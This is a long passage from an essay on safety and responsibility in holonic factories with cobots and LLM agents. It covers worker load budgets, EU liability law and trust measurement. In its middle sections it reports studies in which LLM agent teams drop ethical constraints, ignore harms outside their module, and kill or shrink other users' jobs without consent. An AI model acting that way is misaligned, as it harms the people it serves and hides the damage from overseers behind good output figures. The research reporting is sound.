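A better repair uses the worker's own holon. In Sadik and Urban's cell, that holon accepts jobs and signals whether she is free. It could also hold a budget of 30 handovers for any period of 60 minutes. A cobot's holon would have to request each handover from the budget, and its safety filter would block the movement without a grant. Once the budget ran out, the worker's holon would offer later times and the order holons would look for other routes, as they do when a furnace is full. (It has to be *any* 60 minutes. If the budget refilled on the hour, the cobots could hand over 30 casings between 9:50 and 10:00 and another 30 by 10:10. A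 minimum gap between handovers would stop them from using the whole budget in one burst.)

This works for any number of cobots and any style of bargaining. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues more generally that the "virtue" of a system's components cannot guarantee the system's safety, and that firm constraints belong at interfaces, protocols and resource boundaries, where engineers can verify them separately from the agents' policies.

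The budget allows only 30 of the 60 handovers an hour that the three holons had planned, so half of the casings go to other benches or arrive late. A holon that needs permission for every handover also loses some control over how it carries out its plans, and the field's definition of autonomy included that control. The messages should take a fraction of a second, which hardly matters between lifts two minutes apart. But if the worker's holon crashes, all three cobots have to stop, and engineers adopted holonic control partly to get rid of such single points of failure. Engineers could let each cobot reserve five handovers at a time. That would cut the requests from 30 an hour to six and let the cobots continue through a short outage, though a cobot that lost its order would keep its unused handovers from the others until its reservation lapsed.

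Someone also has to choose the rule for which holon gets the next handover. First come, first served favours the holon that requests one most often, and ranking by deadline favours whoever entered the earliest date.

### Agents that react alike

The cobots would probably still need a budget even if each had an ethical controller that slowed it down when the worker looked tired, because all three would detect the signs at about the same moment. She would still get 45 handovers an hour if each dropped from 20 to 15, and if each paused completely, she would have nothing to do until all three started again together.

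Language-model agents can produce a bad collective result when they all respond to a warning in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave populations of 50 agents a routing tip. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, agents built on GPT crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any single agent on the crowded road would have arrived 69 minutes sooner by taking the other one. Agents built on two other model families also favoured the crowded road but kept using both. In a mixed group of 15 agents and five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, though people would not necessarily do better than agents in a factory.

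The opposite failure also occurs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that left capacity idle even though they all had the same record of its growth. Giving each agent a different private number raised the average number of completed jobs, out of eight, from 6.00 to 7.25 in one model and from 5.04 to 7.25 in another. Giving all nine the same number brought little or no benefit, and one model made the same choice whatever number it received. Different numbers presumably help because they give otherwise identical agents a reason to act differently. An engineer could do something similar with cobots by setting one to ease off at the first sign of fatigue and the next to ease off later. To control the total number of lifts, though, it would be simpler to have the worker's holon count them.

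### Supervisors and switches

Designers of holonic systems have long tried to control how the whole system behaves, mostly for the sake of output. *Self-organized Holonic Multi-agent Manufacturing System* acknowledges that decentralised designs perform worse than traditional central control when nothing goes wrong. Many designers therefore want central guidance during normal operation and local decisions during disruptions.

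The simplest tool is a supervisor holon. If it can remove a machine from the other holons' list before maintenance, it can also remove a worker from that list for the rest of the hour once she has lifted 30 casings.

Other designs change the structure itself, and Derigent and colleagues compare several. ADACOR leaves its hierarchy only during breakdowns. In ORCA, a global optimiser directs local ones until a disturbance makes its schedule unworkable. The local optimisers then take over, and ORCA has no mechanism for switching back. A 2015 design by Borangiu and colleagues can switch in both directions. ADACOR2 moves through arrangements it discovers while running. Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues compared it on a benchmark with the original ADACOR and with purely hierarchical and purely decentralised control in *Behavioural Validation of the ADACOR2 Self-organized Holonic Multi-agent Manufacturing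 System*. In POLLUX, the higher level adjusts "governance parameters" that widen or narrow what lower holons may do. It first simulates several possible switches and adopts one only if doing so improves performance.

POLLUX could solve the problem of the casings by lowering each cobot's cap from 30 to 10 whenever three cobots serve the same person. But this switch would probably score as a loss in the simulation, because it halves the handovers. It would pass only if someone had included the worker's load in the measure of performance.

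Derigent and colleagues name two main drawbacks of switching designs. These designs can be nervous, meaning they switch too often and too fast, and they can make switches that turn out to be unnecessary. Researchers have not really investigated the burden of a switch. Some of it would fall on workers, whose pace and tasks might change each time. ADACOR2 can also find a new arrangement in the middle of a shift, which nobody has inspected. That is a good reason to keep the worker's budget outside the part of the system that reorganises itself.

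### Language models on the production line

Holons have traditionally followed rules that engineers wrote. Researchers are now replacing some of those rules with language models, which can respond to faults that nobody listed in advance. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Industrial Agentic AI* and find that it is at an early stage and often depends on predefined workflows. They also find that the agents are not aware enough of the overall process to coordinate well by themselves.

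One answer is to put a language model above the other agents. In Lim and Kovalenko (2025), *A Large Language Model-Enabled Control Architecture for Dynamic Resource Capability Exploration*, a central controller chooses a substitute when a machine fails and may extend what the substitute does, for example by lengthening a robot's reach. Before the change takes effect, a validation program checks it against the substitute's operating bounds and safety limits. If the change fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. In their simulations, the design improved throughput. However, the program checks each machine only against its own limits, so it would approve all three cobots at 20 handovers an hour.

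In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison of structures. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, simulated a small demonstration line in which six modules around a hexagonal conveyor put wooden blocks on plates, inspect them and send them out. In two of the designs, each module had its own language-model agent. The orchestrator design added a conveyor agent that directed the other six, while in the peer-to-peer design the six module agents messaged one another without a conveyor agent. In the third design, a single agent ran everything. All three designs used Gemma 4, an open model small enough for one workstation. The team ran each of nine tasks ten times per design.

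| Task | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five standard tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One module has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| A module signals success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor signals success but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Mean of all nine | 87% | 93% | 93% |

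Peer-to-peer agents therefore did as well as a single agent overall, which is encouraging for holonic control. The exception was the conveyor fault. The orchestrator had a view of the whole transport network and sent plates the other way round in all ten runs, while the peers had to pass the diagnosis from one agent to the next and failed in half of their runs. The single agent also had a view of the whole network but got stuck in long loops of retries, so a wide view was not enough by itself. With ten runs per task, the difference between 40% and 50% is not meaningful, and Köhle and colleagues point out that a shared conveyor in the middle puts the peers at a disadvantage. Still, a worker's total load is more like the conveyor fault than the defective blocks, because no single module has the information to detect it.

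Only one of the nine tasks involves a person. When a magazine of blocks is empty, the agent requests a refill and waits for an operator to confirm it. The researchers measured how many orders succeeded, how long they took, and how many tool calls and how much text the models needed, but nothing about the operator, who has no workload in the simulation and never refuses a request.

Before each decision, a central program in the simulator removes every action that is physically impossible at that moment, such as inspecting a plate that is not in the inspection module. A designer could use the same program to remove "hand over a casing" from every cobot's options once a worker's budget has run out.

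### When each agent minds its own module

None of the factory experiments gave the agents an ethical choice, but researchers have done so with teams of software agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with simulated consultancy and software teams on 12 tasks. The teams served business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less well. Agents working on a narrow sub-problem dropped the ethical constraints that applied to the whole job, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

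Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 95% of the cases in the test group would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose which target to give up. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, and each programmer got one module.

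Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower when it worked as a team than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. A factory could not safely infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

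Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. They used a language model to search the agents' transcripts for three behaviours: testing the finished program on real data, discovering missed cases, and trying to fix them. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents came across the harm but left it alone because it lay outside their module. On the sepsis task, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. On the news task, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the 84% is an association.

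They then tried to make the teams safer. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, and includes the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

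The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. Mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, which should worry anyone who plans to rely only on an ethical controller in every cobot.

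Ten consulting tasks, some with dubious clients such as predatory lenders, gave similar results for Opus 4.1, though most other models had smaller gaps. All five models came from Anthropic. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) also points out that no study of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams behaved worse than the same model alone, which is a slightly weaker finding than that good agents make bad teams.

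Trentesaux and Karnouskos also ask the reverse question, whether a factory can be good when some of its parts are bad, and here the evidence is thinner and mixed. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that a few hostile agents could tip a whole population into bad behaviour that persisted after the manipulation stopped. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a writing system in which one agent drafts, a second checks facts against the sources and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. Given an impossible assignment, the system moved over five rounds from attempted fabrication towards refusing and suggesting alternatives. This is a single case, but the worker's budget relies on the same separation of duties, since the holon that requests a handover is never the one that grants it.

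### One agent per person

Srinivasan's agents shared a goal, but order holons compete. The closest parallel to order holons is in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), where each agent serves a different user and all draw on one limited resource. The paper compared such teams with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four settings, and the teams did worse in every setting.

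In the first setting, between four and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With the model Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%, or 7% when its agents could not communicate. Participation fell sharply as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a factory manager who looked only at output could easily mistake the interference for good coordination.

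In a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. Often an agent had all the facts and still did not book the patient. For four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did at least as well as teams that could, though they still shared patient notes and a calendar. This resembles the ants in PROSA, which coordinate by leaving bookings with the machines instead of talking to one another.

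Different remedies worked in different settings. For the computing budget, adding an agent to lead the team helped at every team size, even when that agent could only advise. In a third setting, where personal assistants arranged a joint meal or trip, giving one lead the sole right to place the order made almost no difference. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages did help. With the check, 73% of Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just ran them again. In the clinic, clearer instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95% over all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents can therefore outperform a central one if someone has worked out which rule they need.

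### From software teams to a shop floor

These results apply only partly to holonic manufacturing. A conventional holon follows a fixed rule and cannot reason its way out of a duty as a language model can. Software agents also deliver a finished product, whereas a cobot works all day beside someone who can complain or press stop. The researchers deliberately built tasks in which the goals conflict or the resource runs short, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to routine production.

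The structure of the problem carries over better. A worker's time and strength are a shared resource, like the computing budget, and several order holons draw on them for unrelated customers. Holons also have narrow tasks by design. If no holon is assigned to add up the demands on each worker, the total goes unchecked, whether the holons run on rules or on language models.

The case for a safety lead is weaker. Its factory equivalent would be a holon responsible for the people on the line, with the power to overrule the others. PROSA's staff holons can only advise. Advice was enough for the computing budget, but Srinivasan's lead could change anything, and nobody tested a version that could only advise. A designer who has to choose today would be wise to let such a holon overrule the others on anything that can injure someone, and perhaps only advise on the rest.

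The casings example shows that such harm is possible. How often it would occur in a real factory, and how much preventing it would reduce output, remain open questions. A test would start with holons that had each passed the same individual checks, to rule out a bad component as the cause. It would compare separate limits, a shared budget, a supervisor holon and one central controller on the same orders. The orders should be tight enough for cobots to compete for people, a new holon should join mid-shift, and a sensor should fail without warning. The researchers would record each worker's heaviest hour and the factory's output. They should report the result for the worst-off worker as well as the average, since Ezaki and colleagues warn that a better average can hide an unequal burden.

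If separate limits caused no more overloaded hours than central control, Trentesaux and Karnouskos's doubt would matter little in practice. If a budget removed the overload while reducing output only slightly, that would resolve the doubt for anything a program can count. Much of this could be simulated, because counting handovers requires no model of fatigue. Later rounds would need real workers, who do things a simulation would probably leave out, such as letting an extra casing through to help a colleague whose order is late.

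## Who answers when an agent harms a worker

In a hypothetical case, a cobot that normally hands over aluminium housings runs out of them. The product holon, which stores the recipe, allows an 8-kilogram steel housing as a substitute. The scheduling holon, a program that decides which machine does which job, finds the usual machine for steel parts busy and books the cobot. The cobot's holon accepts the job because the housing weighs less than the cobot's listed maximum load of 10 kilograms. It moves the arm at 1 metre per second, which its safety filter allows. A worker then walks up to the bench. The filter orders a stop when she is 1.09 metres away, but the housing hits her and breaks her wrist before the arm stops.

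Three suppliers wrote the three programs, and each program made a decision that its rules permitted. The distance of 1.09 metres was right for aluminium, but the heavier steel lengthens braking from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If the worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, she and the arm together cover 1.31 metres before it stops, so they meet about half a second after the filter reacts, while the arm is still moving at roughly 0.25 metres per second.

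### Who could have prevented it

The cobot's manufacturer controlled the brakes and the filter. It knew that heavier loads take longer to stop, and we assume its manual lists stopping times for several loads. It could have built a filter that varies the distance with the load, but it could not know what this factory would make. The suppliers of the other two programs knew even less, since neither program stores where people stand or how an arm brakes.

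The integrator, the company that joined the parts into a working cell, measured the stopping time and entered 0.3 seconds. When the cell was installed, only the integrator had access to the recipe, the scheduling rules and the filter settings together. If the recipe already listed steel that day, the integrator should have foreseen the problem. If the employer's engineer added steel six months later, the integrator has a better defence, although it probably sold the system on the promise that jobs could change.

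The employer now controls the recipe, the layout, the training and any checks made when a part changes. The shift supervisor had the authority to stop the cell, but he didn't have the information he needed to prevent the accident. He was told only that a substitution had kept the order on time, and he may get forty such messages a day. He is also the easiest person to blame, because he was the nearest human with a stop button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

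On these facts, the integrator is mostly responsible if steel was in the original recipe, and the employer is mostly responsible if somebody added it later without checking the stopping time.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers would say that a machine that learns can injure a worker without anyone being to blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally blame someone for an outcome only if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. When a machine learns, its programmer no longer determines what it does and its operator cannot predict it, so there may be no person who meets these conditions, and blaming the machine achieves nothing.

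Negotiation makes the problem worse, because each holon's choice depends on offers from the others. Suppose the scheduling holon has learned a rule that nobody wrote: after months of results, it books steel jobs at the cobot's bench just after the shift changes, when the bench is usually empty and the jobs finish sooner. One evening the worker stays late and the arm hits her. The scheduler's supplier can blame the factory's data, the factory can say it never knew about the rule, and the cobot's manufacturer can say the arm only carried out a booked job.

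The opposing argument is that people can be responsible for an accident without foreseeing it in detail. The owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite without having predicted whom the dog would bite. Likewise, an integrator who puts a robot arm beside people and lets other programs choose its jobs can foresee that some job will eventually be heavier than anyone planned, or come at a worse time. Someone also controls the decision to run an unpredictable system beside people.

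Employers and manufacturers already have legal duties that apply to such decisions. The 1989 European framework directive on safety at work requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to the work, even when they hire outside specialists. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defects, even if nobody was careless.

This is a good answer to who should pay but a weaker one to who is to blame, since a company or its insurer can compensate the worker without anyone admitting a mistake or changing the system. In the steel housing case, though, there is hardly any gap in responsibility. Somebody entered 0.3 seconds, and nobody made sure that the number changed with the part. The scheduler's learned habit leaves a larger gap, but a filter set for the real load would have protected her whatever the scheduler had learned, so the people responsible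 for the filter are still partly accountable.

### What the log would have to hold

An investigator must find out what happened before applying these arguments. The ethical controller that Trentesaux and Karnouskos proposed would not help much here, because it keeps a record only when it decides by simulation. Its classifier would probably have labelled every step with the steel housing as normal, so it would have no record of the job that broke the worker's wrist.

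For a negotiated decision, the investigator needs the messages between the holons, the data each one had at the time and the options they rejected. A useful log of the accident might look like this:

| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Product holon offers steel; recipe version 12, with the name of the engineer who approved it | Who allowed the heavier part, and when |
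| 14:02:11 | Scheduling holon compares three offers and picks the earliest finish; no field for braking time | Whether a safer machine was free, and what data the scheduler lacked |
| 14:02:12 | Cobot's holon accepts 8 kg against a limit of 10 kg | Which check it made |
| 14:02:40 | Safety filter starts the job with a stopping time of 0.3 s, unchanged since installation | Whether anyone updated the setting |
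| 14:06:31.20 | Scanner detects a person at 1.09 m; filter orders a stop | Whether the filter worked as designed |
| 14:06:31.67 | Force sensor registers contact | When the arm hit her |
| 14:06:31.80 | Cobot's holon reports "stop completed" | Only that the arm eventually stopped |

The devices must share an accurate clock. Contact came 0.47 seconds after the order to stop, so if the force sensor's clock was half a second behind, the log would show the arm hitting her before the filter reacted. The factory must also store the log outside the holons, because in PROSA much of the evidence would disappear with the order holon and its bookings.

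Storing every message would take a lot of space, because order holons send what-if queries all day. A designer could keep only the route each order holon adopted, the best one or two it rejected, and all the safety data. Even this smaller log would show where the worker was minute by minute, so it matters to her who besides the investigator may read it.

### Why "completed" is not enough

The last log entry correctly records that the arm stopped, but somebody who read only that entry would conclude that the safety system had worked.

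*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in engineering software. In its running example, an agent redesigning a cold plate, a part that cools a battery, has to widen the channels from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program may save the file and report success even though the width is still 1.5. A simulation may then run without error on the old geometry and produce a well-formed report on the wrong design. Wang and colleagues therefore want the system to compare the object before and after the change, and to treat the tool's message as evidence only that the tool ran.

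They apply the same principle when one agent hands work to another. The first agent should pass on a fixed reference to the object, its version and configuration, what actually changed, which features the next agent must preserve and any unresolved observations. The second agent then makes its own checks, because the first agent's report that it has finished cannot replace them. Two favourable reports are not independent evidence if both rest on the same faulty data.

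Another rule from Wang and colleagues allows a positive result only if there are no confirmed violations and no required facts are missing. If the braking time for steel had been on the list of required facts, the cobot's job would have waited until someone measured it. But somebody has to put it on the list, and Wang and colleagues found omitted mandatory checks in their tests. Their prototype made no hazardous changes in 29 cases, but they say this measures conformity with a fixed specification, not the probability of safety.

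Their framework covers design, simulation and related engineering software inside one company. They explicitly exclude physical safety certification and the allocation of responsibility between organisations. The framework could help an investigator reconstruct the accident with the steel housing, but it would not establish that the cell was safe or divide the blame among three suppliers.

### The law in December 2026

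Much of the relevant European law is changing within a few weeks. For an accident in the first week of December 2026, the product rules are still those of older directives from 1985 and 2006. The new dates are as follows:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
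| AI Act, high-risk uses on its own list, including some management of workers | 2 December 2027 (postponed) |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (postponed) |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | To apply by 2 August 2028 |

**The Machinery Regulation.** Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), machines that someone arranges and controls "so that they function as an integral whole" count as one machine. An integrator who assembles a cell is therefore its manufacturer, as is an employer who assembles one for its own use. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover risks from the interaction of the parts, which closely matches the steel housing case. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* notes that the requirements are aimed at manufacturers, so the duties of an employer who only uses the cell come from other laws.

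Responsibility for later changes is harder to assign. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part affected, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change and the change creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety controls, or new measures for stability or strength. Adding steel to the recipe increased the risk, but correcting one number in the filter may not count as adding a protective device. And if the integrator designed the cell to accept new parts and holons, it will struggle to argue that it never planned for them.

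The regulation also bars a machine and its operators from changing a safety function's settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space. An outside body must take part in assessing any safety component that itself learns, such as a camera system that detects people.

Manufacturers must enable records of interventions and new versions of safety software to be available for five years, and records of the safety system's decisions for one. Both exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for them. The scheduler's choice of the cobot was probably not a safety decision in this sense, so the one-year record might include the filter's order to stop but omit the negotiation that made the order come too late.

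Manufacturers have objected to part of this. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the five-year log and related security rules because standards were not ready. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. The July 2026 changes to the regulation did not move its starting date.

The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems were going to apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, moved machinery to another list, and only a few of the Act's provisions now apply to it. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. According to Eurogip, a French occupational-risk body, manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under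 the AI Act.

The Omnibus also redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI used solely to optimise performance does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The safety filter is clearly a safety component, at least if it contains AI. The scheduling holon is harder to classify. Its purpose is to optimise performance, and it contributed to the injury without failing or malfunctioning, so its supplier has a good argument that it falls outside the definition. A scheduler that assigned tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits could still be high-risk under the Act's separate list of uses.

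**The Product Liability Directive.** The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that this includes developers of AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to learn and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The integrator could therefore hardly defend the cell by showing that each part worked well alone.

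The injured worker still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if she shows the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

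If several companies are liable, the injured worker can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. The employer's contribution to the accident does not reduce what a manufacturer owes her, though her own fault may. The maker of a sound component is not liable just because someone combined it badly with others, so the supplier of the product holon would probably not be liable.

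There are two weak points. The first is that she has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but the record of safety decisions has to be kept for only one year, so a sensible lawyer would ask for it at once. The second is that a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available up to the time it gave up control of the product. This defence would not help with the steel housing, because engineers know that heavy loads take longer to stop. It might help with behaviour that a scheduler had learned, and in that case the law leaves the responsibility gap open, except in countries that exclude the defence.

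A directive also needs national laws to take effect. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Another proposal, an AI Liability Directive, was withdrawn before it became law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back.

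**The United States.** An American worker with the same broken wrist would normally claim first on workers' compensation, insurance that pays for treatment and part of her lost wages whoever was at fault. In return, she usually cannot sue her employer, though federal law separately requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. She can sue the manufacturers under state law, where many courts would expect her to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A filter that adjusts to the load would be an obvious one. American courts have no general rule that presumes in her favour when the technology is complex, but they would let her demand far more documents and testimony before trial than most European courts would. She would therefore get some money quickly, but a court would decide which company caused the accident only if she sued, which she may never do.

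### Where each view puts the responsibility

If a cobot makes ethical decisions, the people who wrote its rules and chose its default behaviours have to answer for those rules and defaults, because the program has no money and punishing it would be pointless. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" with their own legal responsibilities, but all the laws described here put the duties on people and companies.

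Those who prefer proven limits hold responsible whoever set the limit and declared the machine safe, which in the steel housing case is the integrator. Those who look to the organisation of work would first ask why the employer let a recipe change reach the bench unchecked, and who decided that the supervisor needed only a message that the order was on time.

European product law now clearly favours limits. It requires fixed bounds on safety functions, makes one party responsible for the assembled machine and gives no credit for a machine's moral reasoning. Workplace safety law is closer to the organisational view, since it holds the employer responsible for the work as a whole. Even the Machinery Regulation partly reflects that view. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and psychological stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles such as "avoiding a machine-determined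 work rate".

That principle could matter to the worker who has been fitting housings at the cobot's pace for seven hours. If she develops a shoulder injury and can show that the manufacturer ignored the principle, a court may presume that the cobot was defective. But if the cobot could have run at any pace and her manager chose one housing every 20 seconds, the cobot may not be defective, and her claim would be against her employer under national law.

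## How workers' trust is measured, and whether machines should measure it

Suppose the worker with the broken wrist returns to her bench after two months. An engineer has corrected the stopping time, and she has watched the arm, carrying a steel housing, stop well short of a dummy. She may believe that the arm will stop for her, but also that her managers would let another untested part through if it kept an order on time. If someone asked her whether she trusts the robot, she could honestly answer either yes or no.

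Nobody can tell whether a worker trusts a machine too much or too little without measuring both the machine's reliability and the worker's trust. Psychologists mostly measure trust with questionnaires. Some engineers want robots to estimate it continuously from the way people move, and to change their own behaviour in response.

### Trust in what, and in whom

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Performance trust is the belief that an agent is competent and reliable. Moral trust is the belief that it is ethical, open and well-meaning. The questionnaire has 20 items of one to three words each, which people rate for a particular robot, person or animal. They can tick "Does Not Fit" if an item seems absurd for a machine, and they do so more often for simple robots, especially on the moral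 items.

Malle and Ullman started with 62 trust-related words and expected to find two kinds of trust, but the ratings suggested more. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into two to six groups, and the names they gave the groups matched five ideas: competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. When people rate a particular agent, though, their answers usually fall into just two clusters, performance and morality.

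An online experiment partly supports the split between trust in a robot's performance and trust in its morals. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle analysed answers from 759 people who read short stories about robots, such as one that picks out airport passengers for searches. The robot changed in the second half of the story. For example, it might complete its task four times out of ten instead of seven, or start to disregard the airport's procedures. Ratings of reliability and capability moved together, and so did ratings of ethics and sincerity. However, evidence about one quality also shifted the ratings of the others. Participants spent about four minutes on the study and did not interact with a robot.

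*Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used a real robot, a humanoid 32 centimetres tall controlled by a hidden operator. After the robot deliberately violated participants' trust, moral trust fell clearly (p = 0.003), but performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). Technical problems left only 14 of the 24 participants, so the second result is weak evidence that performance trust held steady.

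A worker's reliance on a cobot is easier to record than her trust in it. A program can count how often she overrides the cobot, checks its work or presses pause. But she may have to rely on it whether or not she trusts it, and employers may be in a similar position. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that nearly half of the EU employers in one survey distrust AI for staffing decisions, yet 42% already use it. If those groups overlap, some employers rely on software that they do not trust.

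In a holonic factory, it also matters whom or what the worker has in mind. She might trust the cobot, the holarchy that sends it work, or the employer that runs both, and each for different reasons:

| Object of trust | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot | The arm will stop before it hits me | Hardly applies to a machine that follows fixed rules |
| Holarchy | The schedule will not change every ten minutes | The heavy jobs will not keep coming to my bench |
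| Employer | Somebody tests the brakes when a part changes | Nobody will use my tired days against me |

A worker who rates a cobot low on benevolence may be judging the manager who set its pace. If so, making the cobot's movements slower and smoother would not change the worker's opinion of the manager.

### A questionnaire for industrial robots

The best-known scale for factories covers only the first of these objects. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2015), in *The Development of a Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-robot Collaboration*, began by interviewing 21 people who had just taken two steel pipes from each of two robot arms. The interviews lasted four minutes on average. All 21 mentioned how the robots moved, 20 mentioned the reliability of the robot and its gripper, 18 the robot's size and 17 their own safety.

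Charalambous and colleagues turned these themes into 24 statements, which 155 people rated on a five-point scale after working with one of three robots. Sixty people fitted plastic parts onto pipes held by a single-armed robot, 50 did the same with a two-armed one, and 45 pinned an aerospace part that a much larger arm had set down. The researchers dropped 11 statements that correlated weakly with the rest. They then looked for groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, dropped three more, and kept ten statements in three groups.

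| Factor | Statements | Example | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe co-operation | 4 | "I was comfortable the robot would not hurt me" | 0.80 |
| Robot and gripper reliability | 4 | "I knew the gripper would not drop the components" | 0.71 |
| Motion and pick-up speed | 2 | "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable" | 0.61 |

Cronbach's alpha indicates how consistently people answer a group of statements, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The third factor is below that, but Charalambous and colleagues consider this acceptable because the scale is new and the factor has only two statements.

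The scale is short, and its statements are concrete enough for an engineer to act on, for example by inspecting the gripper if most workers distrust it. But every participant came from a university, 99 of the 155 had no experience of robots or automation, and the experiments took place in laboratories. Charalambous and colleagues say that the scale still needs to be validated with factory workers.

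The method also limited what the scale could measure. Someone who has handled four pipes has no reason to mention a deadline, a supervisor or the seventh hour of a shift, so none of the 24 statements covers them. The statement closest to trust in the people behind the machine, "I had faith that the robot had been programmed correctly", was dropped during selection. The scale therefore measures whether people feel safe with a robot arm and expect it to work. A high score does not show that this trust is well calibrated, because 45 out of 50 would be reasonable for an excellent gripper but dangerous for a poor one.

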